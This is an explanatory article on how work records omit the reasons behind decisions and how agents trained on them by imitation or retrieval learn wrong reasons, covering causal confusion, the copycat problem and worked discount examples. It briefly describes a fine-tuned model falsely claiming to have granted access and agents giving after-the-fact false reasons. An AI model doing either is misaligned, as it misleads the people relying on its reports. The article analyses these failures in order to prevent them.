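# Decisions in work records that depend on context the records never captured

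## Work records and how agents learn from them

Organisations keep *work records*, which are stored traces of the work people do. For example, a help desk stores a ticket for each request, a finance system logs who approved each invoice, and a sales database holds the price at which a deal closed. Companies increasingly use work records to build AI agents, software that uses a learned model to take actions such as answering a ticket or approving a request, with little human involvement.

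A work record usually holds a decision and some of the facts around it. It may leave out the fact that decided the matter, because the decision-maker heard it by phone or because everyone in the office already knew it. Such a fact is an *unrecorded reason*. An agent that learns from the record can then make the same decision for the wrong reason, and people may not notice until a case arises where the right reason would lead to a different action.

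Most of these records were created to review past work. Process mining, the field that reconstructs how an organisation works from its software's event logs, has long used them to model processes and find bottlenecks. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026), an agenda paper for that field, proposes that logs should now help agents judge whether to take a proposed action. This requires more of the records, and whether they are adequate depends on what people put into them.

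### What the records hold

The resolution section of an incident form in ServiceNow, a help-desk product, has four fields: who resolved the incident, when, a category code, and notes. According to ServiceNow's *Resolve and close an incident*, the notes are for documenting how the technician resolved the incident. The section has no field for why the technician chose that fix over another. An administrator can edit the description and several other fields after closure, so a ticket read a year later may not match what the technician saw. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, lets customers make chosen fields mandatory for resolving an incident. PagerDuty's *Required Fields on Resolve* says the purpose is to collect consistent data for analysis and reporting after the incident.

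The conversation in a ticket holds more than the form does. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) used about 15,000 tickets from Purdue University's research computing centre, in which a single field contained the user's problem, clarifying questions, staff replies, signatures and quoted e-mail. But staff wrote those replies to get one user working again, and had no reason to explain to a later reader what they and the user both knew.

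Software teams keep similar records in issue trackers such as Jira. For *Smells Depend on the Context*, Montgomery, Lüders and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 companies about problems with these trackers. Teams define their own issue types, fields and workflows, and some leave fields such as priority empty. The interviewees thought many of the practices that researchers list as warning signs were harmless in their own setting. An empty field may cause a team little trouble if its members can ask one another, but an agent that arrives later can see only the empty field. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) points out that people who file an issue, especially from outside the organisation, probably don't realise how much they know about it and have left out.

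Approval logs record even less. Salesforce's *ProcessInstanceHistory*, a reference page for the company's sales software, lists the fields kept for each approval: the person assigned to the step, the person originally assigned, the status, the time elapsed, the number of reminders and the object up for approval. The comments field can be left empty, and there is no separate field for the reason. For supplier invoices, Oracle's *Approval and Notification History* lists the approver, the date, the amount at the time of the response, and comments. It has a column for why an invoice was held but none for why it was approved. The log does distinguish between approvals by a person, approvals by a configured rule, and approvals forced through by an administrator. These records serve auditors well, because auditors want to know who approved how much and when.

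### Two routes from record to action

One way to use such records is to train a *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. *Behavioral cloning* trains the policy to predict the action a person took from what the record held at the time. It is a form of *imitation learning*, the family of methods that learn a policy from examples of someone else's behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the standard set-up, in which the learner has an observation X and the expert's action A at each time t, and uses all such pairs to learn a mapping from X to A. This procedure does not identify which parts of X the expert acted on.

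*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) applies this to office work. Its software logs each on-screen action an operator takes and the interface element involved, along with the chat history, timestamps, business line and routing details. The developers convert these logs into state-action pairs and train a policy on them. The state excludes anything an operator learned from a colleague at the next desk, unless it left a trace in the logs.

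Training on written answers follows the same pattern as training on clicks. Barezi and her co-authors fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, on 11,244 pairs of a user's question and the staff's resolution. The raw resolutions were risky to train on because in many of them staff reported something they had done, such as "I've added you to the standby queue", and in others they described an outage that was over by evening. A model trained on these will generate false claims that it has granted access, which it cannot do. The team had a language model rewrite the resolutions as guidance for users, then removed a further 632 pairs that still contained a claimed action or a temporary condition. They name "faithful reproduction of the wrong thing" as their largest quality risk.

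The other route leaves the model as it is and gives it past cases to read as precedents when a new one arrives. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for faults in telecom networks. One of its agents searches about 130,000 past tickets, fetches up to 80 candidates, and has a language model rank them by relevance. The system then combines these precedents with evidence from system logs and technical documents. The designers do not trust precedent alone, because a similar ticket may describe a related but different fault, and the cause it suggests may conflict with the current fault's logs.

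The Purdue team tested both fine-tuning and retrieval on the same 400 tickets. The fine-tuned model's answers were closer to the staff's resolutions, scoring 0.27 against 0.12 for retrieval on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in content. Part of that lead arose because the reference answers had been rewritten in the same way as the training texts. Two language models used as judges disagreed on correctness. One scored the fine-tuned model at 3.19 out of 5 and retrieval at 2.58, while the other gave 3.21 and 3.15, a gap within statistical error. When the reasons for a decision were never recorded, the choice of method matters less than one might hope, because retrieved precedents and training examples both lack those reasons.

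### A worked example

Suppose a company caps the discounts its sales staff may give, and a director decides on requests above the cap. She receives 1,000 of them, 500 from large customers and 500 from small ones. She approves a request exactly when an account manager has phoned her about a promise that the company made to the customer after an outage. This happened for 300 large customers and 100 small ones. Nobody enters the call in the record, which shows only the customer's size and the decision. (The case is invented, but *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, an essay on the investor Ashu Garg's newsletter, describes discounts that an executive approves on a video call, where the record shows only the final price.)

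| Customer size | Requests | Calls, hence approvals | Refusals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Small | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 40% |

Two hypothetical imitators receive only customer size as input. The majority imitator makes the decision the director made more often for each size. It approves all 500 large customers, matching the director 300 times, and refuses all 500 small ones, matching her 400 times, so it agrees with her in 700 of 1,000 cases.

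The rate-matching imitator approves at random, with a probability of 60 percent for large customers and 20 percent for small ones. For large customers, it matches the director's decision when both approve (0.6 × 0.6) or both refuse (0.4 × 0.4), which is 52 percent of the time, or 260 of 500 cases. For small customers, the same calculation (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) gives 68 percent, or 340 of 500 cases. On average, it matches the director in 600 of the 1,000 cases.

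The same training run can produce both imitators. A model that learns to predict the director's decisions from customer size will estimate a 60 percent chance of approval for large customers and 20 percent for small ones. Developers get the majority imitator by having the agent take the likelier action, and the rate-matching one by having it choose at random with those probabilities. No other use of customer size gets more than 700 decisions right. If an imitator approves large customers with probability q, it is right in a share 0.4 + 0.2q of those cases, which is highest when it approves them all. If it approves small customers with probability q, the share is 0.8 − 0.6q, which is highest when it refuses them all.

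On average, the rate-matching imitator approves 400 requests, 300 from large customers and 100 from small ones. These totals match the director's, so it would pass an audit that checked only totals. Yet half of its approvals go to customers who had no promise, and it rejects 200 who did. It is right 600 times, no more often than an agent that refused every request. Matching the statistics of past decisions therefore does not show that an agent has learned the reason for them. The majority imitator's higher score does not show this either, because that imitator has no more information about promises than the rate-matching one.

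### Why a good score on old records can mislead

Developers usually test a policy on records held back from training. Here the result would be the same, because the held-back records come from the same year and the same outages, and the majority imitator would again be right about 70 percent of the time. Suppose that next year the outages hit mainly small customers, so that 100 large and 300 small ones have a promise. The director's rule still works, but the majority imitator is now right in only 300 cases out of 1,000, and the rate-matching imitator is right in 440.

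This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training records and those the agent meets in use. An agent can also cause one. De Haan and colleagues stress that once the imitator chooses the actions instead of the expert, its actions change what it later observes. For example, if large customers find out that every request now succeeds, more of them will ask.

Reasoning about such changes requires distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain this with a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects the slipperiness of a pavement. Looking only at days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes gives the probability p(s | d), where s is slipperiness and d is the running time. But the season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, so those days may differ from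 others in rainfall. Switching the sprinkler on for ten minutes regardless of season is an *intervention*, written do(d), and means that the season no longer affects the sprinkler. The resulting probability, p(s | do(d)), gives the effect the farmer wanted to know.

In the discount example, the director approves 60 percent of requests from customers recorded as large. If someone overwrote the size field with "large" in all 1,000 requests, the same 400 calls would come in and she would still approve 40 percent, because the field predicts her decision but doesn't influence it. De Haan and his co-authors prove, under mild assumptions, that predicting an expert's actions under interventions requires the correct causal graph, which here means knowing which inputs the expert acted on.

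The season in the farmer's case is a *confounder*, a variable that affects two others and so makes them vary together. A confounder missing from the record is a *hidden confounder*. The outage behind the director's phone calls would be one if it also made customers more likely to leave. The sales records might then show that customers with discounts leave more often than the rest, and an agent that learned from outcomes as well as decisions could conclude that discounts make customers leave.

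### Three errors to keep apart

An agent may rely on a correlate even when the record contains the cause. Suppose the account manager does tick a box for an outage promise, and the billing system adds a "special price" tag after the director approves. In finished records, the tag predicts approval perfectly. A new request doesn't have the tag yet, so an agent that learned to look for it will refuse. This is called *causal confusion*, or causal misidentification. De Haan's group illustrate it with a driving policy that brakes only when the brake light on the dashboard is already on. Because the data contained the information the agent needed, a better training method might find it.

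A different problem arises when the cause of a decision is missing from the records. In the original example, no column records the call, so choosing better among the columns cannot help. More records of the same kind would not help either, because a million rows would fix the rates of 60 and 20 percent more precisely but leave the ceiling on accuracy at 70 percent. The majority imitator grants 200 discounts that nobody promised and denies 100 small customers the discounts they were promised, and it cannot tell which customers these are.

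An agent can take the right action and give a false reason for it. In the 300 cases where the majority imitator rightly approves a large customer, it does so because of the customer's size. If it explains that the director favours large accounts, the explanation is wrong all 300 times, and a score that counts only decisions will not reflect the error. Such an explanation is an *after-the-fact rationale*, a reason for a past decision written from the record by someone who did not make the decision. It can also persist beyond the case if it is stored with a rule. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) propose a shared store of rules for a company's agents. Each rule has a "purpose" entry for its rationale, and repeated corrections by staff can become candidates for new rules. They want people to approve what is added, but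 a reviewer who had never heard of the phone calls would have little reason to reject a rule favouring large accounts if its stated purpose were plausible.

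## How the reason for a decision goes missing from the record

To learn what a work record leaves out, researchers need a second account of the same work. Some have interviewed the people who did it, and others have recorded them doing it. For *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) interviewed people at Microsoft to trace the histories of ten software bugs, then compared each history with what the company's systems had stored.

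### Ten bugs at Microsoft

The researchers picked nine of the bugs at random from product divisions' databases, all closed within two weeks of the start of the study. A customer-support engineer pointed them to the tenth, which a customer had reported. They started with whoever had last touched the record and worked backwards to the bug's discovery, interviewing 26 people and collecting e-mails and documents.

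They wrote four histories of each bug, each drawing on more evidence than the last. The first used only what a program could extract from the bug's record. The second added e-mails and other stored material that a program could match by name, keyword and date. For the third, a person read everything and made inferences, such as guessing from a passing remark that two groups had held a discussion, then searching for it. The fourth added the participants' own accounts. The table gives the number of events in each history for four of the bugs, and the total for all ten.

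| Bug | Bug record, by program | With e-mail and other stores, by program | With a human reader | With interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by a customer | 17 | 78 | 149 | 220 |
| Failure in a build test | 19 | 119 | 119 | 141 |
| Security flaw | 11 | 11 | 138 | 138 |
| Closed as "Won't Fix" | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| All ten bugs | 103 | 315 | 519 | 617 |

The number of events found for the customer's bug grew from 17 to 78, then 149, then 220. Across all ten bugs, the records held one in six of the events the researchers eventually found, while a person who read every electronic trace could find 84 percent of them.

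Counting only missing events understates how much the electronic traces left out. Interviews added no events to four of the ten histories. But the full set of traces omitted important details in nine of the ten cases, so at least three of those four histories included every known event but lacked other important details. The bug records alone were incomplete in all ten cases and wrong or misleading in seven.

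The missing detail was often a reason. Aranda and Venolia list "why" questions that were especially hard to answer without the participants: why a tester filed a bug although she suspected a false alarm, why a developer made one colleague a required reviewer and another an optional one, and why nobody touched the record of a customer's bug for weeks after frantic e-mail and minute-by-minute updates. In interviews, the answers often explained the whole history of a bug. An agent trained on the same data would have the reviewer assignments and the weeks of silence as examples to imitate, without the reasons for either.

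The researchers then sent a survey to 1,500 Microsoft developers, testers and program managers, and 110 replied. They asked each person to reread the record and e-mails for the last bug that person had played a main part in resolving. Ten percent said the field recording how the bug was resolved was inaccurate. The root cause was incomplete, inaccurate or missing in 26 percent of records, and the corrective action in 35 percent. Because only 7 percent of those surveyed replied, the exact figures deserve little weight. The true rates may be higher, because respondents probably did not know everything that had happened either. Half of them counted four or fewer people directly involved in their bug, but when the researchers traced ten bugs themselves, they found more than 15 people involved in three of them.

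### Conversations that leave no trace

Most face-to-face conversations at Microsoft left no record in any database, though they sometimes determined what happened to a bug. One team met in person every day to decide which bugs to fix, and discussed most of them for a minute or less. At that pace, people are unlikely to write down why they decided not to fix a bug.

Medical researchers can measure this kind of loss by comparing patients' records with recordings of their consultations. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009) includes one such comparison, in which the records contained 83 percent of the blood pressure measurements taken, but only 31 percent of the advice on smoking and 29 percent of the counselling on alcohol. This is probably because a blood pressure reading is a number with its own place on the chart, while advice is only spoken.

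In 99 percent of the consultations where doctors gave no smoking advice, the record correctly showed none. An entry is therefore good evidence that the doctor gave advice, but a missing entry is poor evidence that the doctor did not. Suppose that doctors advise 100 patients on smoking and do not advise another 100. At these rates, the records of 69 patients in the first group and 99 in the second would not mention advice. A policy that treats a missing entry as "no advice" would be wrong about 69 of those 168 patients, or 41 percent.

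Notes can also describe things that never happened. *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 notes by 36 physicians with recordings of the visits, made secretly by actors posing as patients. Physicians need extensive notes to be paid, which can conflict with the need for accurate ones. Weiner and colleagues concluded that nobody should assume the record reflects the care a patient received, and warned that notes of services never provided may inflate estimates of the resources used.

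*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019) compares nine emergency physicians' notes on 180 patient encounters with audio recordings and the reports of observers in the room. According to UCLA Health's press release on the study, *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*, the observers were not physicians and may have missed details that a doctor would have noticed.

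When an agent learns from notes, an examination that was recorded but never performed may do more harm than one left out of the notes. If the notes show a normal examination before every discharge, the agent can infer that the examination was the reason for the discharge, even when the physician never performed it.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared notes from 49 primary care visits in the health system for US military veterans with recordings of the visits. Of the 49 notes, 45 had an assessment and plan, but only 25 gave the reason for the visit. A later reader of the other 24 would usually know what the clinician intended to do but not what had brought the patient in. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Patient Concerns Often Missing From Medical Records*, nearly half of the notes also contained information that was absent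 from the transcript. Some of this may be error, but some may be what the clinician saw or remembered from earlier visits, which an audio recording would not capture.

### Relationships and disputes over ownership

It was unclear which group was responsible for two of the ten Microsoft bugs, and the groups argued over it. In both cases someone had diagnosed the bug correctly early on, but the others ignored the diagnosis amid many e-mails. One of these bugs took 59 days. If a model used such records to estimate how hard a type of bug is to fix, it would count the time people spent arguing as technical difficulty.

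Bug records name an owner, but in the survey that person was driving the resolution only 34 percent of the time and had nothing to do with the bug 11 percent of the time. In 10 percent of cases, the main people who worked on the bug did not appear in the record. If a company trained an agent on the owner field to assign new bugs, the agent could predict the field well and still send most bugs to people who would not drive the fix.

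A group's history can matter as much as a dispute. One developer fixed a bug shortly after its discovery by copying hundreds of lines of code from his old company, which Microsoft had bought, and connecting them to the new product. In the database, this looks like extraordinary speed. His group was still keeping its own culture and practices while it settled into the division. A colleague who knew this would have read the entry differently. Loan officers rely on similar knowledge about borrowers, which economists call soft information.

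### What insiders already know

People rarely write down a constraint that all their colleagues share. At Microsoft, where a group was in the release schedule strongly affected what it decided about new bugs and how quickly. A team might postpone a bug in the week before a release and fix an identical one a month later. Unless someone had noted the schedule, the two records would differ only in their dates and outcomes.

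The sociologist Harold Garfinkel came across the same difficulty at a psychiatric clinic in the 1960s. His 1967 essay on "good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records, translated into German as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000), describes an attempt to find out how the clinic chose among applicants for treatment. An agent trained on the clinic's files would have to work out the same thing.

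Garfinkel's coders, who had degrees in sociology, searched the files of 661 cases. They could almost always establish the patient's sex. The decision of the intake conference, where staff considered each applicant, was missing in 8.0 percent of cases. The reason for turning a patient down was missing in 19.7 percent, and the name of the staff member responsible for the conference in 50.3 percent. The researchers dropped the reasons for ending treatment from their analysis because the files contained too little information about them.

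Information is missing from records partly because it takes time to collect. Staff can note a patient's age and sex almost at a glance, but they have to ask about past jobs. Garfinkel doubted that money for more record-keepers would solve the problem, because staff also had to collect information for future purposes that nobody could specify. Writing candidly also carried well-known risks for their careers and for the clinic.

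Garfinkel's main explanation is the purpose of the files. A record of instalment payments, which he calls an actuarial record, follows fixed rules, and anyone who has learned the rules can work out the balance. Clinic staff instead collect documents in case they must one day show that they treated a patient properly, a use he calls contractual. They cannot tell in advance which point they will have to defend, so they keep fragments that a colleague could later assemble into a case. To make sense of the fragments, the colleague has to know the people in the file, the people who wrote it, how the clinic works, and the history they all share. A language model given the same file may have plenty of general knowledge about clinics, but it lacks this acquaintance with the people.

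Garfinkel's evidence comes from one clinic, and he did not test his claim that stricter management would not cure the problem. His argument is most convincing where an organisation may have to defend its decisions to a court or an inspector. It is weaker for a help desk, where few people will reopen a ticket, but it fits approval logs, where giving a reason is optional.

Sometimes people do write the reason down, but outside the official record. Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* distinguishes between the administrative and clinical documents that nurses keep. Most of the administrative documents go into the patient's medical record, but most of the clinical ones do not, even though nurses find them more useful in their work. If a hospital trained an agent on the medical record alone, the training data would lack most of the notes that its nurses relied on.

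### Menus that force a reason into a fixed list

A form with fixed answers can distort a reason even when the person filling it in knows the reason and wants to report it. Garfinkel describes a clinician who faces a yes-or-no question and is convinced that either answer would misrepresent the case. A note in the margin might help, but the same problem arises throughout the form and with many patients, so the clinician would have to write countless notes. Those who follow the form's rules instead can misreport a case because they want to be helpful. The terms on a form can also change meaning when the clinic changes its procedures, even though the wording stays the same. An agent that learns from several years of forms may then find that the same ticked box stands for different facts.

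Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, measured how often people chose the wrong option from one such menu. They read 7,401 resolved issue reports from five open-source projects and checked whether each report's type, such as bug or feature request, matched the work developers had done. The type was wrong in 42.6 percent of all reports, and 33.8 percent of those filed as bugs were not bugs. One researcher classified every report, and a second independently checked only those that the first thought had the wrong type, so the true error rate could be higher. The figures also depend on definitions, since no clear line separates a new feature from an improvement.

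People seem to mislabel reports more often when the tracker offers fewer report types. Three of the projects used Jira, and two used Bugzilla, which has fewer types by default. In the Jira projects, at most 9 percent of the reports filed as feature requests were really something else, compared with 57 and 60 percent in the two Bugzilla projects. Herzig and colleagues explain that Bugzilla users with neither a bug nor a feature to report had no other label to use.

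Issue reports may be mislabeled for several reasons. Many trackers set the type to "bug" by default. The person who files the report chooses the type, often without knowing how the program works inside. Developers could correct it once they understand the problem, but by then they have little reason to. The errors carry over into anything built on the labels. On average across the projects studied, 39 percent of the files labeled defective had never had a bug.

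Choosing the wrong menu option can hide the reason for a decision even when the recorded action is correct. One of the ten Microsoft bugs was marked "Won't Fix" when it should have been marked "By Design". Nobody changes the code in either case, but "Won't Fix" suggests that the team accepted a fault, while "By Design" suggests that it saw none. An agent that learned from the wrong label could conclude that the team tolerates faults of that kind.

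### Entries made before or long after the decision

Behavioral cloning assumes that people make entries when they make decisions, but one Microsoft team resolved a bug before anyone had created its record. Two other bugs stayed open in the database long after they were resolved because the person who should have closed them forgot. In the survey, people had discussed 9 percent of the bugs at least a week before filing them, and a third of those at least a month before.

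If someone writes the record afterwards, the description of the problem may already reflect the answer, unlike the description in a new ticket. If someone closes a bug late, an unrelated event from that day can look like the trigger. All ten records also contained meaningless events, such as edits made to many bugs at once. A learner that treats every change as a decision will search for reasons for these too.

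After fixing a bug, developers are also supposed to link its record to the code change. In the Microsoft survey, this link was missing for 23 percent of the bugs whose fix involved a code change. For *The Missing Links* (Bachmann, Bird and colleagues, 2010), a core developer of the Apache web server reviewed every code change from a six-week period, more than 500 in all, and identified those that fixed bugs. The researchers found serious problems in the data. They also cite earlier work suggesting that linked fixes are a biased sample of all fixes. If so, an agent that learns only from linked fixes will get a distorted picture of how the team works.

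### Workplaces where people write everything down

Aranda and Venolia studied one very large company, and acknowledge that only replications could establish how far their results apply elsewhere. They expect to find the gap at other companies too, because it depends on how much information people can capture with little effort. But they think it may be smaller in open-source projects, where contributors communicate mostly in writing and keep the messages.

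The study of mislabelled reports partly supports this idea. All five of its projects were open source, and people had still chosen the wrong type for two reports in five. But the researchers could correct these types by reading the report and its comments, and by looking at the code change where those did not settle the matter. An agent that reads the comments should therefore do better than one that reads only the fields. However, the researchers were checking what kind of work developers had done, and did not examine whether the comments also gave the maintainers' reasons for accepting one change and refusing another.

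Remote work might have a similar effect, since colleagues who cannot drop by each other's offices have to send a message or make a call. The Microsoft study is too old to settle this, as none of its ten histories included a video conference. Messages leave text, but someone has to connect it with the right ticket. The history of the security flaw in the table grew from 11 events to 138 only when a person pieced the stored traces together. A call leaves no account of what people said unless someone records it or takes notes.

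Interviews can recover some of what is missing, but only while people remember it. Aranda and Venolia chose bugs that had just closed, and still could not finish tracing the history of some of them because participants were unavailable. When a company wants to train an agent on several years of tickets, many of the people who made the decisions will have forgotten their reasons or left.

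## Copying something that only accompanies the decision

Causal confusion can arise even when a record contains the cause of a decision, because the record also contains things that merely accompany the decision. De Haan and colleagues identified the problem in imitation learning in 2019, and later work builds on their examples and experiments.

### How the confusion arises

De Haan and colleagues compare the policy that waits for the brake light with one of the same design that receives the same camera images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well on recorded drives, but only the policy with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The researchers regard the other policy's worse driving, despite the extra information from the dashboard, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

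They explain this with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. At each moment the agent observes n variables, X₁ to Xₙ, and the expert takes an action A. Only some of the variables, such as a pedestrian in the road, have arrows to A. The dashboard light has no arrow to A, so it is a nuisance variable. But the previous observation and action, together labeled Z, affect everything the agent observes now. If the driver saw a pedestrian and braked a moment ago, the pedestrian is probably still there and the light is now on. The light then predicts the driver's continued braking as well as the pedestrian does, although the pedestrian is the cause.

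Held-out records cannot reveal the mistake, because the light accompanies the same driver's braking there too. Once the policy is driving, its own actions replace hers in Z. The light comes on only after braking starts, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on never brakes. Switching the light on and off while she drives would show that it does not affect her braking.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a linear policy, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let M be a table of inputs with one row per demonstration, and let W be the expert's true weights, so her actions are MW. If some inputs always vary together, there are non-zero weights V for which MV = 0. The weights W + V then reproduce every demonstration, because M(W + V) = MW.

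For example, suppose two inputs are always equal in the records and the expert uses only the first, so her weights are (1, 0). The weights (0, 1) fit her actions equally well, as does any pair that adds up to 1. These weights give different results only when the inputs differ. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the expert's weights give 1 and the weights (0, 1) give 0.

### Fields that staff fill in after the decision

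The "special price" tag that a billing system adds after approval causes the same problem, and the discount example shows how much harm it can do. Suppose staff enter an exception code after the director approves a request. In the old records, all 400 approved requests then have a code and none of the 600 refused ones do, so a learner that uses the code predicts every old decision correctly. Live requests have no code yet, so the agent refuses all 1,000. It is right about 600 and wrong about the 400 from customers with a promise.

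The table compares agents that read different fields and take the more likely action, assuming live requests have the same mix of customers and promises as the old ones.

| Fields the agent reads | Right on 1,000 old records | Right on 1,000 live requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 |
| Customer size | 700 | 700 |
| Exception code | 1,000 | 600 |
| Customer size and exception code | 1,000 | 600 |

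A developer who chose fields by their accuracy on old records would keep the code, because dropping it means 300 fewer correct predictions on those records. But the system would then make 100 fewer correct decisions in use than it would without the code.

People would soon notice an agent that approves nobody. The failure would be harder to notice if account managers sometimes entered the code early because they expected approval. If the managers did so for 100 of the 400 promised discounts, the agent would approve those 100 and be right 700 times, as often as an agent that reads only customer size.

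The obvious precaution is to train on each record as it stood just before the decision. This requires an edit history with timestamps, which show when someone typed an entry and not necessarily when the event happened. If the director approves by phone and an assistant enters the code before logging the approval, the code will still seem to predate the approval.

### Experiments with the previous action

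To produce the effect deliberately, de Haan and colleagues gave imitators access to the expert's previous action. The experts were programs that had learned each task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley; Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the list of numbers that the imitator received, without indicating where in the list it was. The comparison imitators received random noise instead. In the Atari games, they overlaid a symbol for the previous action on the screen.

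All the imitators had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitators that were given the symbol predicted the expert's held-out moves better but played worse.

These experiments added a misleading input on purpose. De Haan's group also reproduce results from a more natural case, which Dequan Wang and colleagues studied in a near-photorealistic driving simulation based on the game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies of the same design received overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path.

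| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out drives (lower means better prediction) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy given the recent path predicted better but drove only about half as far. It also collided nearly twice as often, though this difference is less certain because the collision counts varied so much. De Haan and colleagues consider the results strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The results fit that explanation, but the scores alone do not show which inputs the policy relied on, and Wang's group had not attributed the drop in driving performance to causal confusion.

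### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a more specific explanation of why history can hurt. When a car waits at a red light and then drives off, the driver's recorded actions are a long run of braking followed by a long run of accelerating. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts all but one of them correctly, and it can work out the previous action by comparing the last two camera frames. When the policy drives the car, it repeats its own last action, so it never leaves the traffic light. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and they expect it where an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the agent can recover earlier actions from its inputs.

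Recurring office decisions can meet both conditions. Suppose a director reviews a customer's discount every month for two years and withdraws it once. Copying the previous month's decision correctly predicts 22 of the 23 decisions after the first, but an agent that worked this way would never withdraw a discount.

To test for copying, Wen and colleagues trained policies to imitate an expert from pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it, reasoning that a policy that copies its own earlier actions should be easier to predict than the expert. The imitators were easier to predict in all six tasks. Their prediction error was about eight times lower than the expert's in Hopper and nearly 40 times lower in Humanoid, which simulates a human body. Imitators that were more predictable relative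 to their experts tended to earn less reward. One simulated walker fell over because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some imitators in another task never started moving.

Deleting the history is a poor solution because a single observation may not contain enough information. In these tasks, one observation gave the positions of the robot's joints but not their speeds. Adding the previous observation improved the average reward in five of the six tasks, despite the copying. In an office, last month's decision may also be a legitimate reason for this month's, for instance if the company guaranteed a price for a year.

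Wen and colleagues therefore remove only part of the information about the previous action. Their policy first condenses its observations into an internal summary. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from this summary and the expert's next action, and training also rewards the policy for making this prediction difficult. Since the adversary already has the next action, the policy gets no extra reward for discarding information that the two actions share.

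This raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296 in a walking task, where the expert scored 2,428, and from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780. In Humanoid it reached only 671, against the expert's 4,963. The method requires developers to know beforehand that the previous action is the misleading input, and it has not yet significantly improved results with camera images. Asking an expert may work better when one is available. In the walking task, DAgger, a standard method in which the expert says what to do in situations the imitator has reached, scored 2,170 with 1,000 queries but only 701 with 100.

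### Finding out which inputs matter

De Haan and colleagues proposed a method that does not require developers to know the misleading input beforehand. They found that statistics from the demonstrations were not enough to identify that input. In MountainCar, the nuisance variable shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, which falls between the 0.377 and 0.707 bits shared by the two true causes. Causal discovery programs try to separate causes from correlates by calculating how much information each variable adds once the past is known. Here each of the three variables added only 0.013 to 0.027 bits, because the past already determined their values.

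Their method first trains a single network to act as a separate policy for every subset of the inputs:

1. Describe a subset by a list G of n zeros and ones, where a one means that the policy may use that input. There are 2ⁿ such lists.
2. For each training example, draw a list at random and multiply the inputs X by it, so that the excluded inputs become zero.
3. Give the network the masked inputs together with G, and train it to predict the expert's action. The policy for subset G is then π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.

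Trial runs then determine which subset to keep:

1. Draw a subset, at first with equal probability for each, and let its policy perform the task once.
2. Record the total reward, and fit a linear model that predicts reward from G. This gives each input i a weight wᵢ.
3. Draw the next subset with a probability proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ), so that inputs associated with higher rewards appear more often.
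4. Repeat, and finally keep the most probable subset.

If an expert can answer questions, her answers can replace the rewards. The algorithm runs a mixture of the policies to collect situations, picks the ones where the policies' actions differ most, and asks the expert what she would do in them. It then looks for the subset whose policy best matches her answers.

For the discount records, n is 2, and the four subsets are the rows of the earlier table. The two that include the exception code tie for first place on old records, but customer size alone would do best in trial runs on live requests. The company would need to score each trial, perhaps by having the director review the agent's decisions. Removing the code would raise the agent's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, but no further, because neither field records the phone call.

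In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct inputs within tens of attempts and recovered most of the lost performance. A method that compares the agent's runs with the expert's needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well in Hopper. Querying the expert also identified the correct inputs in both tasks and led to higher rewards than DAgger with the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

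The Atari games were harder because a screen is not a list of separate variables, so the researchers used another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs using these numbers undid the damage from the symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries did not work in the games. The method works best if each number describes a separate feature of the situation. When the researchers deliberately mixed MountainCar's variables, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

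De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated their solution only in synthetic settings, which were simpler than the realistic ones they had in mind. Wen and colleagues later tried the solution on their own tasks. It scored 145 in Hopper, compared with 293 for plain behavioral cloning, and could not run on the two tasks with the most inputs. Wen and colleagues also point out that every experiment in the original paper had added the previous action, so its results cover only the copycat form of causal confusion.

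### Learning what the expert paid attention to

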